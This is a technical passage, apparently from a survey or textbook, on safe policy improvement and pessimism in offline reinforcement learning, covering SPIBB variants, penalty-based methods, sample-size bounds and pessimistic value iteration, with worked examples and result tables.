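Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, divide the methods in this field into two groups. Some restrict the set of policies, as SPIBB does. Others lower the estimated values of uncertain actions and then optimise freely. Scholl and colleagues tested three methods from the second group:

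- **Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP)** subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from the mean reward of each state-action pair.
- **R-MIN** gives every pair with $N_\wedge$ or fewer records the worst possible value, $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. It does this in every round of backups, so actions that lead to uncertain pairs lose value too.
- **DUIPI** estimates the variance of each $Q$-value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. The original version sometimes chose actions that nobody had tried, so Scholl and colleagues added a rule against this.

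In the state with four actions, R-MIN would always take action 2. RaMDP's choice depends on $\kappa$. If the run ends after this decision, RaMDP takes action 4 when $\kappa$ is below about 2.2, and action 2 when it is between 2.2 and 4.9. Above 4.9 it takes action 1, only because that action has the most records.

RaMDP showed this sensitivity in the 2019 grid experiment. With $\kappa = 0.003$, it was one of the two best methods on average, although some of its policies failed badly on small datasets. At 0.002 or less it behaved much like Basic RL, and at 0.004 or more the agent avoided the goal. In theory, $\kappa$ should be about 100 for this task, where the total reward is never more than 1.

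Scholl and colleagues ran their comparison on the random problems and on a task called Wet Chicken, in which a person in a small boat tries to stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. The river is a grid of 25 positions, and the reward increases towards the waterfall. A boat that goes over returns to the start. The current is strong on one side of the river and the turbulence is strong on the other. The person can drift, paddle left or right, or paddle back at half or full strength.

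The baseline is a sensible heuristic that goes to the middle of the river and paddles back there. It takes a random action 10% of the time to add variety to the data. Its performance is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a uniformly random policy and 43.1 for the optimal one.

Over 10,000 repetitions, the penalising methods had the best mean performance on both tasks, especially with plenty of data. In the worst 1% of cases, the restricting methods did best on Wet Chicken. They also did best on the random problems with small datasets, but DUIPI overtook them as the datasets grew. DUIPI did poorly on Wet Chicken, apparently because it could not estimate the variance well there. Basic RL was far behind in the worst 1% of cases, and several of the cautious methods also had a better mean.

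A likely reason is that a penalising method can drop a poorly recorded action completely, while strict SPIBB keeps taking it as often as the baseline does. In Wet Chicken, SPIBB therefore keeps copying the baseline's random mistakes until each has enough records, which lowers its reward somewhat on an ordinary dataset. But nothing limits how far a penalised policy can move from the baseline, so an unlucky dataset can harm it more.

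Scholl and colleagues used a grid search to tune each method for each task. The best $\kappa$ for RaMDP was 0.05 on the random problems and 2 on Wet Chicken, while the best threshold for SPIBB only changed from 10 to 7. Part of the reason is that $\kappa$ is in units of reward, and Wet Chicken has much larger rewards, whereas the threshold is a number of records. An offline user can't run such a search, because it requires the true environment, so a setting that carries over from one task to another is an advantage.

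### A budget instead of a threshold

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB gives the learner no freedom over an action with nine records and complete freedom over one with ten. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for changes in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

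Here $e(s,a)$ is an error margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. Changing the probability of a rarely recorded action therefore uses up more of the budget.

If, in the earlier state with four actions, $e(s,a)$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ and the budget is 0.2, moving all of action 1's probability to action 2 uses 0.13 of the budget. The full budget is enough to move only 0.175 from action 1 to action 4. The second change has the higher estimated value, so the learner chooses probabilities of 0.225, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.275, taking a limited risk on action 4 that SPIBB would not allow.

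Finding the best policy within the budget requires solving a linear program in every state. A faster approximation moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the one with the largest gain per unit of error, and repeats this with the next-worst action until it has used up the budget. On the random problems with a strong baseline, this approximation did better than both versions of SPIBB, both on the mean and in the worst 1%. Basic RL and RaMDP had higher means but were not safe.

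The soft version is better supported by experiments than by theory, because Scholl and colleagues later showed that its safety proof relies on an assumption that can fail. They also tested a variant, similar to relaxed SPIBB, that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. This variant has no guarantee either, but it had the best mean and the best 1%-CVaR of all the SPIBB methods on both of their tasks. The two original versions of SPIBB were the weakest.

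### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it has to know them. This is easy if the baseline is a program, but a hospital's records show what doctors did and not how likely they were to do it. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the frequency of each action in the data:

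$$\hat{\pi}_b(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of records from state $s$. For the state with four actions, this gives 0.59, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.01. Strict SPIBB would then take action 2 with probability 0.94, instead of 0.7 with the true baseline. (The counts in this example are further from the true probabilities than they would usually be, so the effect is exaggerated.)

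The estimate weakens the guarantee. Simão and colleagues prove that the allowed loss grows by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $2\delta'$ is the extra probability of failure. No choice of threshold reduces this term. Otherwise, as they point out, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy. The term also depends on the number of runs rather than the number of transitions, since the steps within a run are not independent.

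The bound is nearly useless as a practical guarantee. For the random problems, which have 50 states and four actions, reducing the extra loss to 0.1 would take about 49 million runs with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta' = 0.025$.

In experiments the loss was far smaller. On the random problems, both SPIBB and its soft version did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. The suggested explanation is that the estimate gives good actions too much probability in some states and bad actions too much in others, and the learner can steer towards the states where good actions are favoured. With very few runs, though, the worst 1% of policies were about as bad as the estimated baseline.

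The helicopter was a harder test because the estimate there had to come from a neural network or from pseudo-counts. The table shows rewards over 1,000 datasets of each size. The 1% quantile is the score that 99% of the policies exceed.

| Method | Mean, 3,000 transitions | 1% quantile, 3,000 | Mean, 10,000 transitions | 1% quantile, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
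| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, network estimate | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft SPIBB, network estimate | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| RaMDP | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double DQN | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, soft SPIBB with an estimated baseline beat the true baseline in 99.6% of datasets. With 3,000, it beat the true baseline in 76% of datasets, and ordinary SPIBB did so in 58%. On the larger datasets, RaMDP had a higher mean than SPIBB with an estimated baseline but a 1% quantile of only 0.23, which is another case where the mean can mislead.

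Soft SPIBB also worked even with a poor estimate of the baseline. An estimate based on pseudo-counts scored only 1.26 when the helicopter followed it directly, but using that estimate, soft SPIBB reached a mean score of 3.45 on the larger datasets.

### Changing only a few decisions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for the baseline's probabilities in a different way. Its algorithm, DPRL, looks for "decision points", which are states where at least one action has $N_\wedge$ or more records and an estimated value no lower than the baseline's average there. In every other state, the policy outputs "defer", and the existing decision-maker chooses the action.

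In the state with four actions, the average value over the 85 records is 1.07. Action 2 has enough records and a higher value, so the policy always takes it. If the threshold were 40 records, only action 1 would have enough. Its value is below the average, so the policy would defer.

To plan, the algorithm builds a smaller model that contains only the decision points. It treats everything between one decision point and the next as a single step, and takes that step's length and rewards from the records.

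Keeping the baseline policy helps when penalties are too harsh. Suppose an action was recorded 100 times and led to a different state each time, and nearly all of those runs ended well. The evidence for the action is strong, but each later state has only one record. A method that penalises rarely visited states lowers the value of all 100 states and rejects the action. Sharma and colleagues built a problem of this kind, and a penalising method did badly on it even with fairly large datasets.

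In another of their problems, eight of the ten actions are very harmful, but the records are too sparse to show it. SPIBB didn't consistently learn a safe policy there. One difference is that SPIBB gives actions with so few records the baseline's probabilities, whereas DPRL never picks them at a decision point.

Sharma and colleagues also report that SPIBB does much worse when it has to estimate the baseline policy. The helicopter results support this finding for ordinary SPIBB on small datasets, but support it much less for the soft version on larger datasets.

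A doctor can read and check a short list of changes, but usually not a complete new policy. However, deferring works only if a person or an older system is still available to defer to. Evaluating the combined policy before deployment also requires some access to the baseline, for example through a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody acts on.

### Forbidden states and online learning

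None of these methods forbids dangerous actions. If the baseline occasionally takes a harmful action and the data contain few records of it, strict SPIBB copies that action. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues combined safe policy improvement with probabilistic shielding. A shield removes actions that are too likely to lead to a forbidden state, and the learner chooses among the rest. A robust shield bases this decision on the worst of the plausible models, so it can block an action just because too little is known about where it leads. The user must specify the forbidden states in advance.

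DeepSPI, an algorithm from October 2025, applies the idea to online learning, where the agent collects new data as it trains. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and each update keeps the new policy close to the current one. The baseline is therefore the agent's current policy rather than a fixed one. Staying close matters less than it does offline, because an online agent can correct its overestimates by acting on them.

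## How much data an improvement guarantee needs

The safety proof for strict SPIBB holds only if the count threshold $N_\wedge$ is large enough. Researchers usually set it between 3 and 20 in experiments, but a useful guarantee requires millions of records per state-action pair, even in small problems.

### Deriving the guarantee

The proof starts with a bound that Weissman and others published in 2003. If the dataset contains $N$ records of an action in some state, the L1 distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities satisfies

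$$P\big(\|\hat{T} - T\|_1 \ge e\big) \le 2^{|S|}\, \exp\!\big(-N e^2 / 2\big)$$

The factor $2^{|S|}$ appears because the estimate could be wrong about the total probability of any set of next states, and there are $2^{|S|}$ such sets.

The bound has to hold for all state-action pairs at once. The probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so the proof gives each of the $|S||A|$ pairs an equal share of $\delta$. This is called a union bound. It leads to the same radius as in robust planning, apart from an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm:

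$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \ln \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

State-action pairs with too few records don't need their own bound, because the new policy takes those actions exactly as often as the baseline does.

Next, the proof bounds the effect of this error on a policy's estimated performance. Let $V_{\max}$ be the largest possible absolute value of an expected return. At each step, the wrong transition probabilities change the expected value of the next state by at most $e V_{\max}$. As with extrapolation error, errors at later steps also affect each state's estimated value, which multiplies the total by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof uses a bound twice this large, so a policy's estimated performance is within $2V_{\max}e/(1-\gamma)$ of its true performance.

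The estimate could be too high by this margin for the new policy and too low by the same margin for the baseline, so the margin counts twice. Any estimated improvement offsets part of it. The new policy therefore meets the safe-improvement criterion with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi,\hat{M}) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat{M})\big]$$

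This is the form that Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, give. (Laroche and colleagues originally printed the logarithm outside the square root, apparently by mistake.) The estimated improvement is never negative, because the learner could always return the baseline. Leaving it out gives a threshold that a user can calculate in advance:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

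Basic RL has a similar guarantee that needs only a quarter as many records per pair, but it needs them for every pair. SPIBB needs enough records only for the pairs where it changes the policy. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the largest error bound over all pairs was 2, the maximum possible, so the basic RL guarantee was useless.

### What each factor costs

Wienhöft and colleagues consider a hypothetical problem with four actions, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = \zeta = 0.1$. With 100 states, the logarithm is about 78 and the factor in front of it is 1.28 million, so the threshold is about 100 million records per pair. The table shows how changing one setting at a time affects the threshold.

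| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Allowed loss $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 | 4 times as high |
| Discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 | 25 times as high |
| States from 100 to 200 | 1.9 times as high |
| Failure probability $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 | 6% higher |
| Actions from 4 to 8 | 1% higher |

A higher level of confidence is therefore cheap, while a smaller allowed loss or a longer horizon is expensive. The horizon can matter even more than the table suggests. If the size of each reward is fixed, $V_{\max}$ can also grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and raising the discount factor to 0.99 would then multiply the threshold by 625. (Laroche and colleagues point out that importance sampling, which reweights recorded runs, scales worse still, since its data requirement grows exponentially with the horizon.)

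Some of the data requirement comes from how the guarantee is proved rather than from the difficulty of the problem. The earlier example with ten alternatives to a known baseline has only one state and ends after one decision, so $\gamma$ can be 0. For $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula still requires about 22,000 trials of each action, although 200 trials of each alternative were enough to reduce the chance of a wrong switch to 2%. The formula has to cover every problem of the same size, and it assumes that the errors for both policies are as large as possible and in the harmful direction.

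### Splitting transitions into yes-or-no questions

The term $2^{|S|}$ makes the threshold grow almost linearly with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by representing the same environment differently.

Suppose an action leads to state 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sequence of two yes-or-no questions can give the same probabilities. The first is whether the agent moves to state 1, and the answer is yes with probability 0.5. If the answer is no, the second is whether it moves to state 2, which has probability 0.6. If that answer is also no, the agent moves to state 3. The probability of reaching state 2 is still $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

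Each question after the first becomes an auxiliary state with a single action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy performs exactly as before. The result is a two-successor MDP, in which no action has more than two possible next states. The records are split in the same way, and later questions have fewer of them because only transitions with a "no" to every earlier question reach them. The proof therefore treats the auxiliary actions like SPIBB's uncertain actions, where the policy always follows the baseline.

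With two possible next states, $2^{|S|}$ becomes $2^2 = 4$. In exchange, the number of states rises to as many as $|S|^2|A|$, and the union bound has to cover them all. The new threshold is

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

which grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. It is lower than the original threshold whenever $2^{|S|}$ is more than $4|S||A|$, which with four actions means seven or more states. Nobody has to build the two-successor model, since it appears only in the proof. The user runs SPIBB as before, with a lower threshold.

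A second refinement uses the fact that the answers to a yes-or-no question are like coin tosses. If the learner starts with a uniform prior, its posterior for the probability of "yes" is a beta distribution. The proof can then use the exact width of an interval that contains the true probability with the required confidence, where the original version used a more general bound:

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 - 2\,I^{-1}_{\delta_T/2}\big(\tfrac{N_\wedge}{2}+1,\ \tfrac{N_\wedge}{2}+1\big)\Big) - \big[\rho(\pi,\hat{M}) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat{M})\big], \qquad \delta_T = \frac{\delta}{|S|^2|A|^2}$$

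Here $I^{-1}_q(a,b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The formula uses the case where half the answers are "yes", because the interval is widest there. It has no closed-form solution for $N_\wedge$, but a binary search finds the threshold quickly.

The next table applies the three bounds to the hypothetical problem. The numbers are millions of records per state-action pair.

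| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 8,900 | 33 | 27 |

Wienhöft and colleagues write that the two-successor bound is better by a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5 at that size and a factor of 10 at about 250 states.

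The paper also acknowledges that the new thresholds are still infeasible in practice. The server-room system records its state at most once every two minutes. At that rate, collecting 16 million records would take about 60 years, even if the room stayed in one state and the controller always took the same action.

Wienhöft and colleagues could not test the guarantee at a useful level, so they compared the bounds at low thresholds. They chose a threshold for ordinary SPIBB, calculated the $\zeta$ that it implies, and found the lower thresholds that give the same $\zeta$ under the new bounds. For example, with 25 states, four actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the two-successor bound reduces a threshold of 100 to about 55. They then ran SPIBB 1,000 times for each combination of threshold and dataset size on the five-by-five grid, Wet Chicken and a resource-gathering task with 376 states.

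On the grid, SPIBB with the beta threshold needed about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB to start improving on the baseline. The results on the other two tasks were similar. A user could get the same benefit by lowering the threshold by hand, so the experiment mainly shows that the original thresholds were higher than necessary.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still describes the beta bound as the best known for SPIBB. Knowledge of the environment can further reduce the amount of data needed, as in the battery example of Petrik and colleagues.

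### Repairing the proof for soft SPIBB

The safety proof for soft SPIBB, which gives each state a budget $\epsilon$ for changes to the baseline, assumes that the error margin grows slowly from one step to the next. Under the baseline, the average margin at the next state and action must be at most $\kappa$ times the current one, for some constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the average margin can grow by at most about 5% per step.

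Scholl and colleagues found a simple problem that violates this assumption. A start state has one action, which leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. Suppose there are four end states, and the log contains 100 records of the start state and 25 of each end state. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records of a state, so it is twice as large at each end state as at the start state. If the records are split unevenly, the average margin grows even more.

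In general, with $n$ end states the margin grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt{n}$, so two end states are enough to violate the assumption for any $\gamma$ above about 0.71. More data does not help, because the records are always divided among the end states.

The counterexample refutes the assumption, but it does not show the algorithm doing harm, because with only one action every policy is the same as the baseline. However, this kind of branching is common. On the random problems from the earlier experiments, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

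Their repaired algorithm adds a condition. For each state and action, the learner averages the returns that followed in the log, which gives an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the baseline's $Q$-values. In every state, the new policy's average $\hat{Q}$ must be at least as high as the baseline's:

$$\sum_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \sum_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is then at most $\epsilon\, G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return of a single run.

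In the proof, the true difference in performance is a discounted sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each state contributes $\sum_a Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\,[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)]$, which splits into a part with the estimate $\hat{Q}$ and a part with its error. The new condition ensures that the $\hat{Q}$ part is not negative. The budget limits the error part to $\epsilon\, G_{\max}$ per step, and summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

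The error margin is now $\sqrt{2\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)/N(s,a)}$, without the factor $2^{|S|}$, because the learner estimates one number per state-action pair rather than a whole distribution. The proof also requires the recorded returns for each pair to be independent, which returns from overlapping parts of one long run are not.

### Guarantees compared with actual performance

The user of the repaired algorithm chooses $\epsilon$, so the guaranteed performance is known in advance and does not depend on the amount of data. But with few records, the budget allows hardly any change to the policy.

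Scholl and colleagues tested this on Wet Chicken, with a baseline that takes a random action 20% of the time and has a performance of 29.5. They set $\epsilon = 0.01$, which allows a loss of up to 8 and so guarantees a performance of 21.5, only slightly better than the 20.7 of a uniformly random policy. Even with this weak guarantee and $\delta = 0.01$, the learner needs about 810,000 records of each of two actions before it can move all the probability from one to the other. With 10,000 records of each, it can move about 11 percentage points.

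The experiment compared two versions of the repaired algorithm with DUIPI, which calculates its own performance bound from the estimated variance. One version uses the margin above. The other uses a bound by Maurer and Pontil that accounts for the observed variance of the returns, so it needs fewer records when returns vary little. The table shows the mean performance of the worst 1% of 10,000 policies for each dataset size.

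| Steps in the log | Repaired soft SPIBB | Repaired soft SPIBB, variance-based margin | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The guarantees had to hold in 99% of runs, and they held in all of them. For the repaired algorithm, even the worst policies did far better than the guaranteed 21.5, so its bound is very loose. Halving $\epsilon$ raises the guarantee to 25.5, but with a million steps it lowers the worst-1% performance from 32.1 to 30.9, or from 35.4 to 33.2 with the variance-based margin.

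DUIPI's bound is much closer to its actual performance, and with 500,000 steps it guarantees a large improvement on the baseline. But the bound is not fully proven, because it uses an approximate formula for the variance, ignores correlations between the estimates and assumes that the values are normally distributed. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI returned the baseline with its random actions removed.

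Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of the test. To limit the loss to 8 with $\delta = 0.05$, it would need about two million records per pair on a river benchmark with only 125 state-action pairs. The two-successor and beta bounds would reduce this to about 1.2 million and 0.9 million, still far above 7, the threshold that performed best in their tuning.

### What a threshold of 5 to 20 certifies

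In the hypothetical problem with 100 states, a threshold of 20 gives a $\zeta$ of about 224 under the original bound, 102 under the two-successor bound and 66 under the beta bound, before subtracting any estimated improvement. But expected returns in this problem lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2, and none of the three guarantees rules out any of the possible losses. Without an estimated improvement to subtract, even the beta bound needs about 40,000 records per pair to rule out some of them.

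Galesloot and colleagues say a tight guarantee needs a "prohibitively large" amount of data, and they use thresholds of 3 and 7 in their experiments. One of their tasks, a version of Pacman, has about 118,000 states.

A low threshold still prevents the worst mistakes. If each of the ten alternatives has only two trials, SPIBB with a threshold of 20 keeps the baseline, while Basic RL switches to a worse action in 94% of datasets. But if each alternative has exactly 20 trials, SPIBB may choose freely among them, so it makes the same choices as Basic RL and switches to a worse action in 76% of datasets.

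The evidence for low thresholds comes from simulations in which researchers could create thousands of datasets and measure every policy's true performance. These results show that SPIBB is often safe on similar problems, but they don't give a user with a single dataset the probability that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

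## Penalising actions the data say little about

Strict SPIBB copies the baseline where records are scarce. A learner can instead lower the estimated value of poorly recorded actions and then choose freely, as RaMDP does with a penalty that the user has to tune. A more principled penalty, drawn from statistical theory, is the amount by which an estimate could plausibly be too high. Subtracting it from the estimate gives a lower confidence bound, and a learner that picks whatever has the highest lower bound is called pessimistic.

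### Choosing the highest lower bound

Suppose a learner has records of three actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives action $i$ the margin

$$m_i = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2N_i}}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and $N_i$ is the number of trials of action $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true mean lies within its margin of the observed mean. For $\delta = 0.1$, the margins are as follows (the bounds stop at 0 and 1 because no reward lies outside that range):

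| Action | Trials | Observed mean | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.555 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.143 | 0.477 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.012 | 0 | 1 |

A greedy learner picks action 3 based on two trials, which may have been lucky or typical. A pessimistic learner picks action 1 instead. It also rejects action 2, whose mean is slightly higher than action 1's but comes from a tenth as many trials.

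The guarantee for this rule has a short proof. Let $\hat{a}$ be the action with the highest lower bound, $c$ any other action, $\hat\mu$ the observed means and $\mu$ the true ones. If every true mean lies within its margin, then

$$\mu(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat{a}) - m(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(c) - m(c) \;\ge\; \mu(c) - 2m(c)$$

The middle step holds because $\hat{a}$ has the highest lower bound, and the other two steps use the margins. The learner therefore loses at most $2m(c)$ compared with $c$, however poorly the data cover the other actions. If $c$ has 1,000 trials, as action 1 does, the loss is at most 0.09. For a greedy learner, the same argument bounds the loss by $m(c) + m(\hat{a})$, where $m(\hat{a})$ is the margin of the action it chooses. If that action has only two trials, its margin alone is larger than the whole range of rewards.

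The margin also delays real improvements. Suppose one of the ten alternatives in the earlier example succeeds 70% of the time, while the known baseline succeeds 60% of the time. With 200 trials of each alternative and the same joint confidence of 90%, the learner switches only to an alternative with at least 144 successes. The better action has fewer than 144 successes in about 70% of datasets.

### Why a naive learner needs data on every policy

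Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, extend this comparison from actions to whole policies. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be a policy's true performance, $\hat\rho(\pi)$ its estimated performance, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest estimate. Then

$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \min_\pi \Big( [\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi)] + [\rho(\pi) - \hat\rho(\pi)] \Big) + \max_\pi \big( \hat\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi) \big)$$

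The minimum is small if at least one good policy isn't greatly underestimated, but the maximum is small only if no policy is greatly overestimated. Overestimates are therefore more harmful than underestimates, which is a form of the optimizer's curse.

In the example with ten alternatives and two trials of each, the highest estimate is usually 1.0, for an action whose true success rate is 0.5. The minimum is then $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$ and the maximum is 0.5. Their sum is 0.1, which is exactly what the learner loses by switching. If the learner uses lower confidence bounds as its estimates, every alternative gets 0 and the baseline keeps its known value of 0.6. Both terms and the loss are then zero.

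In practice, nobody knows the errors, but the data may give a bound $u(\pi)$ on the error for each policy. With high probability, the naive learner's loss is then at most

$$\min_\pi \big[\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi) + u(\pi)\big] + \max_\pi u(\pi)$$

while a fully pessimistic learner's loss is at most

$$\min_\pi \big[\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi) + 2u(\pi)\big]$$

A million records from a near-optimal expert make $u$ small for the expert's policy, which is enough for the pessimistic learner. The records hardly reduce $u$ for policies that behave differently, so the naive learner's guarantee stays weak. Buckman and colleagues also consider partial penalties, which leave part of the maximum in place but add less than the full second $u(\pi)$. The best setting is generally between no penalty and the full penalty.

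Buckman and colleagues argue that this worst-case bound often describes typical problems too. Most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and the data can evaluate only a small fraction of them. Some of the poorly evaluated policies will have inflated estimates, and since most policies are bad, the one with the highest estimate is probably bad too.

They tested this on a small gridworld with two penalties. The uncertainty-aware penalty depends on how many records support each decision, while the proximal penalty depends only on how far the new policy moves from the one in the data. In one experiment, they kept the dataset at 2,000 transitions and varied the behaviour policy, which collects the data, from random to optimal. In another, half of the behaviour policy's choices were random, and the dataset grew from one transition to 200,000.

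The results matched the theory. The naive learner did well on varied data and poorly on data from a nearly deterministic policy. Imitation was only as good as the policy it copied, and the proximal learner did somewhat better than imitation. The uncertainty-aware learner did best overall and approached the optimum as the dataset grew. The proximal learner did not approach the optimum, because its penalty remains even when the data determine the environment exactly.

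The researchers then trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from each of four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games. They knew of no useful way to calculate a network's uncertainty, so they used the proximal penalty. The pessimistic learner matched near-optimal behaviour policies and improved somewhat on more random ones. The exception was Freeway, where the naive learner was close to optimal when the behaviour policy was moderately random, while the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation. Staying close to the data can therefore greatly reduce performance when the data are good enough to learn a better policy.

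### Pessimistic value iteration

An algorithm can't calculate a lower bound for every policy separately, because even a small problem has too many. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, put the penalty into the Bellman backup instead. Their pessimistic value iteration applies to tasks with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and works backwards from the last step:

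1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. Calculate a penalised value for each state and action at step $h$, using the formula below.
3. Raise any negative result to 0, and lower any result above $H-h+1$ to that number, which is the most the agent can still earn.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised value, and use that value as the state's own value in the previous step.

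The penalised backup is

$$Q_h(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

The penalty $\Gamma_h$ must be at least as large as the error in the estimated backup for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least $1-\xi$. In finite problems, it can be proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. Online algorithms often add a similar term to encourage exploration, and Jin and colleagues reverse its sign.

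The penalty stops errors from spreading to earlier states. In the earlier two-step example, the learner gave up a guaranteed 0.7 because it valued the next state at 1.0. With the penalty, it values that state at 0.6, so continuing is worth 0.54 and the learner correctly stops.

Jin and colleagues prove that the loss satisfies

$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

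The expectation is over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits in the true environment. As in the three-action example, the pessimistic value is never higher than the learned policy's true value. Along the optimal policy's path, the estimated backup can be too low by at most $\Gamma_h$, and the learner then subtracts another $\Gamma_h$, so each step adds at most $2\Gamma_h$ to the loss.

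For example, suppose the optimal policy takes three steps, and the penalties for the first two are 0.02 and 0.03. The third step has a penalty of 0.02 in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% the agent reaches a rarely recorded state where the penalty is 0.4. The loss is then at most $2(0.02 + 0.03 + 0.018 + 0.04) \approx 0.22$. States that the optimal policy never visits don't add to this bound, even if the log contains no records of them.

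Jin and colleagues identify two sources of loss for a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate. "Spurious correlation" comes from errors along the learned policy's path, which tend to be overestimates because of the optimizer's curse. "Intrinsic uncertainty" comes from errors along the optimal policy's path. Pessimism removes the first source of loss but not the second.

For larger problems, they assume a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. The penalty is then

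$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\,\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records for step $h$. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}$. With shared features, records of similar actions also lower the penalty. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound as well. In the worst case, no algorithm for linear MDPs can improve on this result by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps, so intrinsic uncertainty is unavoidable.

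### Coverage of a single policy

Before these results, theory for offline learning usually required the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that a pessimistic learner needs coverage of only one good policy. They measure it with

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{d_b(s,a)}$$

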